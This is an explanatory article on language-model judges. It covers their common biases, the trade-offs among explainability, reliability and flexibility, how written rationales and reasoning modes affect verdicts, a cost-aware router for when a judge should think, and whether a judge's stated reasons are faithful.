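# Explainability, reliability and flexibility in language-model judges: how the three goals conflict

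## What language-model judges do and what is asked of them

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores, compares or ranks texts, usually ones written by other language models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and others adopted the name. Developers use judges to rank models on leaderboards, to steer training and to pick the best of several draft answers. They want a judge to give reasons that a person can follow, to return the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, and to handle new tasks, criteria and evidence. It is an open question whether one judge can do all three, or whether improving one must make another worse.

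### Why models grade other models

Researchers still use human rating as the standard for measuring other methods, but it is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on answers to 80 questions. Human rating is too slow for a training run that needs new verdicts continuously. People also agree only moderately well. In the same study, two raters picked the same winner 81% of the time when both named one, but agreed only 63% of the time when ties were included.

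The older automatic alternative counts shared words. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in an output also occur in a reference text, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Both take very little compute and always give the same score for the same texts. They also assume that good answers use similar words, which is false of conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out. The model's reply is sensible, but its BLEU score is zero. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap metric in the study reached a rank correlation of 0.36 with human ratings. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating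 system, no metric correlated significantly with human ratings. The ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated with each other at about 0.95.

Automatic metrics do little better on summaries. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared such metrics with expert ratings of 16 summarisation systems and found that ROUGE-L, a common variant, had a correlation of 0.07 with the experts' ratings of coherence. Strong models prompted for a rating agree considerably better with people. On a set of chat replies in *HD-Eval* (2024), a GPT-4 judge had an average correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.23 for ROUGE-1.

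### The judge as a function

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic judge as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the text under judgment, C is everything else in the prompt (the user's question, the instructions, the criteria, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, let the function return two further things beside the verdict, an explanation of it and advice on how to improve the text.

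A judge is less deterministic than the notation suggests. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer to write it as a probability function over the combined input x ⊕ C, because the model generates its verdict piece by piece, as it generates any other text. The same input can therefore produce different verdicts on different runs. Somebody also has to decide which answer comes first and how to word the instructions. The sign ⊕ doesn't show these decisions, but they can change the verdict too.

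Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 judges two answers to a math question. Their standard prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to begin with a short explanation, and to end with A, B, or C for a tie. The question asked what Benjamin pays for five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. Assistant A answered $115 and assistant B answered $295. GPT-4 chose B, explaining that the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 add up to $295. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 gave when it was asked the question without the two answers. Its explanation as a judge is orderly and easy to read, but the total repeats B's wrong answer from the prompt.

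### Scores, comparisons and rankings

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one output and grades it, for example on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. A judge can also rank a longer list at once, which suits search results.

One reason to choose scores over comparisons is that they require fewer judgments. Scoring ten models takes ten grades per question, while comparing every pair takes 45 verdicts. For a hundred models, comparing every pair takes 4,950. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences between answers and may drift when the judge model changes. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models and people agree more when they compare answers than when they score them.

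Converting one format into the other often works. When Zheng and colleagues turned GPT-4's scores into comparisons, these matched its direct comparisons in 97% of the cases where both named a winner. But agreement fell to 70% when they also counted ties, including pairs on which GPT-4 had contradicted itself when the order of the answers changed. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give A a 5 and B a 4 and still fail to choose A when it sees them side by side. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, which violates transitivity, a property that any ranking requires.

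### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards were the first prominent use of language-model judges. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) published scores from a GPT-4 judge next to ratings based on 42,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The Arena-Hard benchmark uses a GPT-4 judge instead of visitors to compare each model's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) uses this benchmark to compare judges.

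In training the verdicts have more direct consequences. The usual recipe, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe it, starts with people choosing between pairs of answers. A copy of the language model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a single number r such that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

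and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher numbers. A judge can replace the people who choose between the answers, or its verdict can serve as the reward itself. Either way the model in training learns whatever the judge happens to like. A leaderboard with a judge that favours long answers gives a somewhat wrong ranking, whereas a training run with the same judge produces a long-winded model.

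Judges also work while a system is running. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, describe systems in which several model instances propose solutions and a judge selects the most feasible one, and others in which a judge decides which retrieved documents are relevant to a question. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) mentions two more uses, content moderation and industrial quality control.

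### How researchers test a judge

Researchers test judges on cases that already have a human verdict, and four sets of such cases are used repeatedly. MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, with expert votes on pairs of answers. RewardBench has nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and the score is the share of prompts on which the judge or reward model ranks the chosen answer higher. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMBar, a hand-built set of 419 pairs in which one output follows the instruction and the other does not, though the one that does not often has the more engaging tone. SummEval has expert and crowd ratings of summaries of 100 news articles for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency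 and relevance. Fabbri and colleagues made it to test metrics like ROUGE, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) still uses it to test judges.

A high score means different things on these benchmarks. MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences, and GPT-4 matched the experts on 85% of the pairs where both named a winner, slightly more often than the experts matched each other. LLMBar measures whether a judge picks the objectively better answer, and expert annotators agree on 94% of its pairs. ChatGPT did worse than chance on LLMBar's harder, adversarial part, partly because Zeng and colleagues had filtered those pairs with ChatGPT-based judges and discarded the ones that such judges mostly got right.

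The tests also become outdated. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*, and models score about 20 points lower on it. *JudgeBench* (2024) covers a wider range of judges, comparing prompt-only judges with fine-tuned and multi-agent ones.

### The common biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is the tendency to favour the longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing. Self-preference is the tendency to favour its own text.

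Zheng and colleagues tested 2023 models for all three biases. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 24% of the time. When they padded lists with reworded copies of their own items, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. They could not reach a conclusion on self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, but they had little data, and a judge may prefer its own text because the text really is better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) still raises this difficulty.

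These numbers are out of date for the strongest judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five models of 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted only changes in verdict beyond those that occur when the same prompt is sent twice. Swapping the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the two older models, and at most 6% for any of the newer ones. The effect of padding has reversed, and all five newer judges mark a good answer down for it. An emotional tone or an invented citation affects them about as much as it affected the older models. Small models still do worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a swap changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, against 12% to 15% for the much stronger MiniMax models.

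### Three demands, and three claims about their conflict

Explainability requires a judge to give reasons that a person can understand and check. Reasons can meet this requirement without being faithful, that is, without reporting what actually produced the verdict, as Benjamin's books suggest.

Reliability means that a judge's verdicts stay the same when only irrelevant things change, such as the order of the answers or the random sample. A reliable judge isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always picks the longer answer is entirely consistent but often wrong.

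A flexible judge must handle unfamiliar criteria, tasks and answer-writing models, and revise its procedure in response to new evidence.

Advocates of model judges tend to promise explainability, reliability and flexibility together. *LLMs-as-Judges*, by Li and colleagues, lists adjustable criteria, written explanations and reproducible results among the strengths of the approach. A paragraph later, it lists among the challenges verdicts that depend on the prompt template and difficulty adapting standards to new domains. The trade-off thesis holds that improving a judge in one respect makes it worse in another. A judge that fails in all three respects would not show this, because it could simply be a weak judge. The thesis consists of three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

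Giving reasons may make a judge less reliable. With GPT-4 as the judge and the same list of rules in the prompt, Zeng and colleagues measured 83.7% accuracy on LLMBar when the model gave only its choice and 80.2% when it wrote its reasoning first. The share of cases in which it chose the same answer after the two answers were swapped also fell, from 91.8% to 88.3%. But having to spell out its reasons may also help a judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites several studies in which written reasoning brought a judge's scores closer to human ratings, though none of them checked whether the reasoning was faithful. Reasoning first also seems to help with maths. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt, and in 6 of 20 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading.

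Typed decision models are a new kind of system that returns a probability for each option and no text. Six of the eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on more than 99.7% of repeated prompts drawn from real user questions, compared with 91% to 98% for the 2026 language-model judges. Yet all eight showed position bias, which has nearly disappeared in those language-model judges. The two kinds of system also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the lack of an explanation causes the bias.

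Another claim is that training for consistency can harm flexibility. A model trained to give stable verdicts on one set of criteria, and on answers from one generation of models, may have learned habits specific to them and may keep applying those habits where they don't fit. *FairJudge* (2026) takes the opposite view, that training can target adaptivity, freedom from bias and consistency together, and that earlier judges fell short because their training took these qualities for granted. Similarly, *CDRRM* (2026) proposes rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for the judge to apply, as a way to make verdicts both steadier and easier to interpret. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges became more consistent when they wrote their own rubrics, which would also let them fit the criteria to the task.

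The last claim is that interactive judging can harm reliability. In a debate, several model instances read and answer one another's judgments before the final verdict. An agentic judge carries out checks, such as running code or looking up a document, before it decides. Each added step is another point at which the outcome can vary, and a judge that reads a bad argument may adopt it. On LLMBar, the discussion method ChatEval, using GPT-4 and the same rules as before, reached 81.5% accuracy and 85.4% agreement between orders. Both figures were lower than those for a single GPT-4 call that gave no reasons. You et al. give two reasons for interaction. Several judges can raise objections that one would miss, and some verdicts need evidence that no prompt contains, such as whether a program runs. Their comparison of five agentic judges on three benchmarks found uneven gains. They fairly note that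 those benchmarks mostly test preferences between finished texts, which leave an agentic judge little to investigate.

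## How judges write reasons, and what that does to the verdict

Each token (a word or part of a word) that a judge writes depends on all the text before it. If the judge writes its rationale first, the verdict depends partly on that rationale, and a different rationale might have produced a different verdict. If the judge gives its verdict first, the rationale can't change the verdict and instead justifies the score already given.

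Developers place the explanation either before or after the score. The standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues puts it first. A GPT-4 prompt in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) requires a first line containing only two scores from 1 to 10, one for each assistant, followed by a full explanation. The sentence that requests the explanation also instructs GPT-4 to avoid bias and ignore the order of the answers. GPT-4 receives that instruction before it scores the answers, so the instruction may improve the scores, but the explanation can't affect them because GPT-4 writes it afterwards.

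### How developers get a judge to explain itself

The simplest way to get reasons from a judge model is to ask for them. In *G-Eval* (2023), the model first reads a description of the task and the grading criteria, then writes detailed evaluation steps. These steps go into the prompt with each text to be graded, and the model fills in a score. Because the steps come from the task and the criteria, they explain how to grade summaries in general but not why a particular summary earned a 3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method's scores for summaries had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, which *G-Eval* reports as far above all earlier methods. It also warns that such judges may favour text written by language models.

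Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, changed the model itself rather than just its prompt. They wanted a judge that could apply any rubric a user wrote, such as whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss. They also wanted to avoid depending on a commercial model whose owner can alter it without notice. In their first experiments, even the largest open model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, applied such custom rubrics worse than commercial models did. So they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on text generated by GPT-4.

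Each training example contains an instruction, a response, a rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, and a reference answer that would earn a 5. The judge learns from these examples to write feedback, then a fixed marker, then the score. Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand the list to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and, for each instruction, a response and matching feedback for each score, for a total of 100,000 responses. Each score appears equally often so that the judge does not learn to favour one.

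GPT-4 wrote Prometheus's training examples with the score already fixed. Given a score of 2, for example, it had to write a response that deserved a 2 and then feedback to match. Prometheus learned from these examples to work in the opposite order, writing the feedback first and deriving the score from it.

The training worked well by the usual measures. On 45 rubrics, Prometheus's scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The raters also preferred its feedback to GPT-4's in 59% of comparisons, though Kim and colleagues used only nine crowd workers, split across three such head-to-head tests. A 2024 successor, Prometheus 2, can either score one answer or compare two. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the 7-billion-parameter version starts from the open model Mistral-Instruct and adds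 200,000 ranked pairs to the original training data.

Reasoning models write far more, because they produce a long intermediate text, usually called thinking, in which they try out steps and check them before answering. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, point out that developers of open models mostly train this skill on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code, rather than on judging. Some developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning specifically for judging. The thinking reads more like working notes than an explanation for a reader. One judge in that study starts with "Okay, let's see" and then goes through the answers one at a time. Several reasoning models let the user switch the thinking off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

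### The judgment distribution

Just before a judge prints a score, it has assigned a probability to every score it could print. These probabilities are the judgment distribution. Most evaluation programs keep the most likely score, which statisticians call the mode, and discard everything else. *G-Eval* takes the mean instead, which adds up the possible scores s, each weighted by its probability:

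mean = Σ s · p(s)

An invented example shows what the mode leaves out. A judge grades two answers from 1 to 5. It gives answer X a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. It gives answer Y a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 3 with probability 0.3. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the program records a tie. The means are

X: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

Y: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7

The judge clearly leans towards X. In random draws from each answer's score distribution, X would win 58% of the time and tie the other 42%.

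Now suppose the judge writes a rationale before scoring. It writes that answer X is correct and clear but lacks an example, and that answer Y is sound apart from a vague ending. After either rationale, almost all the probability may fall on a score of 4. Both mean scores are then close to 4, and the preference for X is lost, even though each rationale is sensible on its own.

The loss comes from using one rationale where the judge could have written many. Write r for a rationale, and x and C, as before, for the text under judgment and the rest of the prompt. The probability of a score over all the rationales the judge might write is

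p(s | x, C) = Σ p(r | x, C) · p(s | x, C, r)

where the sum runs over every possible r. A single run uses one r and reports only p(s | x, C, r). Some rationales would have dwelt on the strengths of X and led to a 5, but they don't appear in that run. One could sample many rationales and average the results, at many times the cost.

### What happens without the rationale

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much this matters. Their four judges, all from 2023 and 2024, were GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9 or picked the better of two, with or without writing a brief explanation first. The test pairs came from RewardBench and the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge got one point for the right winner,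 half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong winner.

Writing a rationale narrowed the distribution of scores in every reported comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single RewardBench answers was 0.039 after a rationale and 0.103 without one. Accuracy usually fell too. When the program took the mean of a judge's scores, judging without a rationale was more accurate in 30 of 40 combinations of model, scoring method and question set. Llama-3.1-8B, scoring RewardBench answers one at a time, reached 72.7% accuracy with a rationale and 79.3% without.

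Most of that gain requires the mean. If the program reads only the most likely score (the mode), dropping the rationale improves Llama-3.1-8B from 69.6% to 72.2%. Across the four models, dropping it raised accuracy on single answers by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. GPT-4o hardly gained with the mean, going from 87.4% to 88.0%, and fell slightly with the mode, from 85.1% to 84.0%. Someone using a strong judge and reading only the printed score therefore has little reason to drop the rationale.

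When the judges had to name the better of two answers without scoring them, the small models were less accurate without their rationales. The accuracies below are percentages on RewardBench, all calculated from the probabilities of the verdicts rather than from the single most likely verdict.

| Judge | Scores one answer, with rationale | Scores one answer, without | Picks the better of two, with rationale | Picks the better of two, without |
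|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

On MT-Bench, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% with a rationale to 33.4% without one, well below the 50% expected from chance. The Prometheus models are trained to write feedback before they decide, but this can't fully explain the drop, because the same model scores single answers better without feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder than scoring one, because the judge must keep track of both texts and relate them, and that a weak model needs to do this in writing. For such a model, the benefit of writing outweighs what is lost from the distribution.

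In a format between the two, the judge sees both answers in one prompt and scores each without naming a winner. Prometheus-2-7B reached 80.9% on MT-Bench in this format without writing a rationale, which supports their interpretation. Writing the two scores seems to serve as the intermediate step that the explanation otherwise provides.

GPT-4o ranked lists of answers less accurately when prompted to compare every pair first than when asked for the ranking directly. The direct ranking agreed with human raters on 86.8% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 83.7% for the ranking built on comparisons. On RM-Bench, a set of answers that differ in subtle ways, the figures were 69.9% and 62.4%. However, the direct ranking also showed the most position bias of the methods tested, and the pairwise comparisons showed the least. In plain two-way comparisons, by contrast, judges that wrote a rationale were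 more likely to show severe position bias, strongly favoring whichever answer was in a certain position.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one rationale prompt per format, that the explanations were brief, and that they did not average over several rationales, which is the obvious remedy for narrowing. They recommend direct comparison for judges like GPT-4o and single scores for small judges, in both cases without a rationale and using the mean.

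### Scores that people can read

Even a score given without reasons can be more or less explainable. A user who receives a 4 can look up its meaning in the rubric, but rubrics don't define a 4.4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that whole-number scores are easier to interpret, and they measured what is lost by using them.

Using only the judge's most likely score produces many ties. On a nine-point scale and without rationales, the two answers' most likely scores were equal for 17% of RewardBench pairs with GPT-4o as the judge, and for 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing mean scores instead identified the right winner in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama's. On pairs without a tie, the most likely scores were about as accurate as the means, so ties account for nearly all of the difference in accuracy.

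A finer scale helps only if the program stops using the mode, the judge's most likely score. When the mean was rounded to the nearest whole number, moving from a nine-point scale to a 99-point one cut GPT-4o's ties from 16% to 3% and brought its accuracy within a fraction of a percentage point of what the unrounded mean achieved. With the mode, ties rose slightly, from 17% to 20%. But a 99-point scale loses much of the appeal of whole numbers, because nobody can write a rubric that separates a 71 from a 72.

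A judge can give its verdict first, keep the whole distribution of scores, and write its reasons afterwards. However, it then justifies only the score it printed and leaves out the others it considered likely. In the invented example, it would explain why X deserves a 4 and never mention the 40% chance of a 5. Wang and colleagues suggest writing a separate rationale for each of several possible scores, though they did not try it. A reader would see the cases for a 4 and a 5 side by side, with their probabilities, which arguably represents an uncertain verdict more accurately than one confident paragraph. But these rationales would not have influenced the scores either.

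### Judges that think at length

The evidence on reasoning models looks quite different. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) judge RewardBench pairs with thinking on and off, using the same prompts. They showed every pair in both orders.

Thinking raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model from 77.1% to 96.1% in the reasoning category, which consists of maths and code. In the Chat Hard category, where the differences between answers are subtle, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. On ordinary chat, where it was already high, it rose from 95.1% to 96.1%. The average improvement across the categories was 10.5 points, using 1.8 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt of the non-thinking model improved accuracy by 4.5 points and used eight times the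 computation.

Jayarao and colleagues found that the thinking judge was also more consistent. It kept its choice in 91% of cases when the answers swapped places, compared with 83% without thinking. When they added a sentence saying that 90% of people preferred one assistant, consistency was 92% with thinking and 87% without. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, the figures were 83% and 74%. In Chat Hard, however, labels such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" on the answers disturbed the thinking judge slightly more than the non-thinking one. Overall, the results contradict the idea that giving reasons makes a judge less reliable.

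On safety questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.7% with thinking, but 95.3% without thinking when given a rubric that spelled out what a correct refusal contains. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety judgments apply a policy, and a model that does not know the policy can't work it out by thinking harder. The 0.6-billion-parameter model seems to have lacked the ability to judge hard cases. On Chat Hard it scored 44.5% without thinking and 46.6% with it, both worse than guessing.

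Zhang and colleagues found smaller gains on a wider range of tests. They compared thinking and non-thinking modes in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Thinking raised the smallest model's score from 70.0% to 78.4% and the largest's from 82.2% to 87.9%. Most of the improvement was in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it was small, and sometimes thinking made the judge worse. The non-thinking judge still wrote a short explanation because the prompt asked for one, so the study compared short rationales with long ones.

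The two studies also measure the extra computation from thinking differently, so their figures for the same model are far apart. Jayarao and colleagues count all computation, which thinking multiplied by 1.8 for Qwen3-4B. Most of that computation seems to go into reading the prompt, since adding examples to the prompt increased it sharply. Zhang and colleagues count the tokens generated for a judgment, which thinking multiplied by about six for Qwen3-4B and by 19 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Their ratios are high because the model generates only a short explanation when it doesn't think.

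Neither study shows what happens when a judge gives no explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* includes a test of this, which covers larger models. Thirteen judges compared answers, first with a detailed explanation and then with strict instructions to print only the verdict. The test measured the share of answer pairs for which the verdict did not reverse when the answers were swapped, so lower is better.

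When the answers came from models of very different ability, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent without the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistency rate rose from 22% to 36%. When all the answers came from one good model and were hard to tell apart, seven judges became less consistent, most of all Qwen3-30B, whose rate rose from 41% to 65%. The other six stayed about the same or improved, and DeepSeek-V3 improved most, from 47% to 35%.

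*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* attributes the split to ability, arguing that weak models need the explanation and the best ones can do without it. This roughly fits the judges that got much worse, but it fits those that improved less well. GPT-4o-mini, which improved from 50% to 42%, had been among the least consistent, and DeepSeek-V3, which also improved, had ranked in the lower half. The test also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the explanation, because some of the thirteen models, such as DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models and can still think before answering when told to print only the verdict. A separate experiment varied the amount of thinking directly by running the open model gpt-oss-120b at its low, medium and high settings. More thinking made it slightly more consistent.

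### Why the results disagree

The results conflict most on maths and code. In RewardBench's reasoning category, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.2% when it explained its verdicts and 81.9% when it didn't, while Qwen3-4B gained 19 points by thinking. But Llama was scoring one answer at a time, whereas Qwen3 was comparing two. When Llama-3.1-8B instead picked the better of two answers to the same questions, a rationale raised its accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3%, so the change of format reversed the effect. The results are therefore consistent for small models that compare answers, which judge more accurately when they reason.

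The kind of reasoning probably matters as well. A few sentences can commit the judge to an opinion without giving it room to check a calculation. That would explain why brief explanations narrowed the distribution without improving the scores, and why long thinking improved comparisons by so much. No experiment has tested this directly by running the same model with no reasoning, with brief explanations and with long thinking, for both scoring and comparison.

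Three cases from Zhang and colleagues show what the task demands. In the first, the right answer depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, which makes eight. The judge in its short mode preferred the answer with more detailed explanations, although that answer had miscounted the factors from 49. The thinking judge did the calculation and chose correctly.

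In the second case, one answer gave iron oxide as the reason Mars looks red, and the other gave copper oxide. Both modes chose the iron oxide answer, and thinking only made the output longer.

The third case was a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The short mode chose correctly. The thinking judge considered which arm to test and which frequency of fork is better, concluded that the question was about something else, and picked the wrong answer. This case counts less against the thinking judge than it seems to, because the short mode gave poor reasons for its correct choice. It praised the winning answer for being more detailed, and greater detail had also misled it about the factors of 7.

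Reasoning helps when the verdict depends on something the judge can verify by working through it. It adds little when the verdict depends on whether the judge has learned a particular fact, and it can do harm when it leads the judge to irrelevant considerations.

A model can be too small for thinking to make up for its weakness as a judge, as the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 was on hard chat. Above that size, Zhang and colleagues find that larger models gain less from thinking because they judge better without it. GPT-4o was by far the strongest judge that Wang and colleagues tested, and its RewardBench score changed by no more than two points in either direction. None of these experiments includes a frontier model of 2026, so it is unclear how large the effect is in the best current judges.

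### Reasoning only where it pays

If thinking helps on some questions but wastes money or does harm on others, a judge should think selectively. Zhang and colleagues built a router, a small program that determines for each case whether the judge should think. Its input is an embedding of the question and the two answers, which is a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. A four-layer neural network turns these numbers into a probability of switching the thinking on.

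To train the router, they ran the judge in both modes on 40,000 pairs with known winners, half of them general and half from maths and code. For each pair they recorded whether each mode chose correctly and how many tokens it used. The router then learns the policy that solves

maximise E[correct] subject to E[cost] ≤ B

where E is the average over the training pairs, a verdict in the short mode has a cost of 1, and B is the budget. A budget of 4 allows an average of four times the cost of the short mode. During training a multiplier acts as a price on tokens. It rises while the router overspends, which makes thinking less attractive, and sinks towards zero when the budget is loose.

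The users of a judge may ask different questions from those in the training data. The cost of thinking varies a good deal too. For Qwen3-4B it was 3.4 times that of the short mode on one set of questions and 11.2 times on another, so a router trained on the first set could exceed its budget on the second. The full method, called RACER, therefore prepares for the worst mixture of cases within a fixed distance of the training data. In practice this means giving some training cases more weight than others. For accuracy, the weight of a case is proportional to

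exp((r̄ − rᵢ) / τ)

where rᵢ is 1 if the verdict on that case was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and r̄ is the average. Cases that the judge got wrong thus count for more. For cost, the weight is proportional to exp((cᵢ − c̄) / τ), so that expensive cases count for more. A smaller τ makes the router more pessimistic.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this problem has a single best policy and that their procedure approaches it at a steady rate. They assume in the proof that any blend of two permitted policies is also permitted. This is not generally true of neural networks like theirs, but they argue that the result still holds for such networks up to an approximation error.

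The clearest figures come from using Llama-3.1-8B for the short mode and, for the thinking mode, a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The short mode alone was right 67.3% of the time. Thinking on every case raised accuracy to 79.9% but took 4.1 times as much compute. The router, limited to 2.5 times the short mode's compute, reached 80.4% using 2.45 times, or about 60% of what constant thinking used. It can be slightly more accurate than constant thinking because it also skips some cases where thinking would have led to a wrong verdict. Switching thinking on at random gave 75.0% and used somewhat more compute than the router.

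The protection against unfamiliar questions can also reduce accuracy. When the new questions cost more to judge than the training data, the version that guarded against high costs stayed within its budget but made fewer correct judgments than the others. Zhang and colleagues switched off the cost safeguard in the main benchmark tests and kept only the one for accuracy.

Letting the judge decide for itself whether to think step by step would be simpler than using a router, but it saved almost no computation in a test with Qwen3 models. When shown the question and both answers and asked whether they needed to think step by step, the models answered yes in more than 99% of cases. Unlike the models, the router has a record of the cases in which thinking corrected a wrong verdict.

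## Whether a judge's stated reasons are the reasons for its verdict

A rationale can influence a verdict and still give an inaccurate account of how the judge reached it. Suppose a judge compares two answers about how vaccines work, picks the longer one, and writes that it explains the immune response in more detail. The detail may have decided the verdict, or the judge may pick longer answers whatever they contain, in which case the stated reason sounds good but didn't decide the verdict. The rationale reads the same in both cases, so studying it more closely won't show which is true.

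An experiment can test whether a judge's stated reasons are the reasons for its verdict. The experimenter pads the losing answer by repeating its existing content until it is the longer of the two, without adding any detail. If the judge then switches to that answer and praises its detail, length was driving the verdict and the rationale was unfaithful.

### Faithful, plausible, useful, correct

A rationale is faithful if it describes what produced the verdict, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Suppose a judge chooses answer B because it is longer, but writes that it chose B for its detail. This rationale is plausible, because long answers are often more detailed and people often want detail, but it isn't faithful. If the judge wrote that it chose B for having more words, the rationale would be faithful but unconvincing.

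Neither quality determines whether the verdict is correct. A judge that picks the longer answer for its length, but gives another reason, may still have picked the better answer. If a judge adds up a bill wrongly, reports that total and bases its verdict on it, the rationale is faithful but the verdict is wrong.

Whether a reason is useful to the reader is a separate question from whether it is true. The confession about word count would be very useful, since the reader would know to ignore the verdict. But true reasons can be useless. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows this with decisions made by fixed rules and explained by language models. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to bar it. The model Gemma-4-12B explains only that the assets are too high.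 This is true, and the rule it cites did apply, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be refused because of the home.

Arunkumar proves that an explanation shows the applicant a way to succeed only if the facts it cites include at least one from every independent reason for the refusal. Across 20 models, 17,859 explanations of refusals with several reasons stated at least one true reason in full. In 37% of these, the applicant still could not succeed by changing the cited facts. Language-model judges asked to check whether the reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations, but a strong judge did spot the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Similarly, if an answer has two serious faults and a judge's rationale names only one, the answer may still fail after a developer revises it according to that rationale.

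### From an explanation to transparency

People who call model judges transparent usually argue that a judge gives sensible reasons in ordinary language that a reader can follow, and that these are the reasons for its verdict. They conclude that the reader can see how the judge decides and can catch it when it decides badly.

A reader can confirm that a judge's stated reasons make sense, but cannot confirm by reading them that they are the reasons for its verdict. The conclusion depends on the assumption that they are.

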